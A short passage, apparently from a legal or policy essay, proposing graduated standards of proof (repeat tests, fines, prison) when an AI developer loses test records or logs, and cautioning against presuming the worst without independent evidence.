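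A better rule would require different levels of proof for different consequences. Repeat tests and limited presumptions should not require proof of intent, because the developer controlled the record and can usually repeat a test more cheaply than an outsider can reconstruct one. Fines should require at least carelessness, and the developer should have to show what it did to protect the record. Prison sentences should require proof of intent, as they do under section 1519.

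Even a limited presumption can be harsh. If the missing log concerns a possible attack on a hospital, presuming the worst could make the developer liable for deaths its model did not cause. In such a case, a court should require some independent evidence that the model was involved, such as the hospital's network records, before it applies the presumption.
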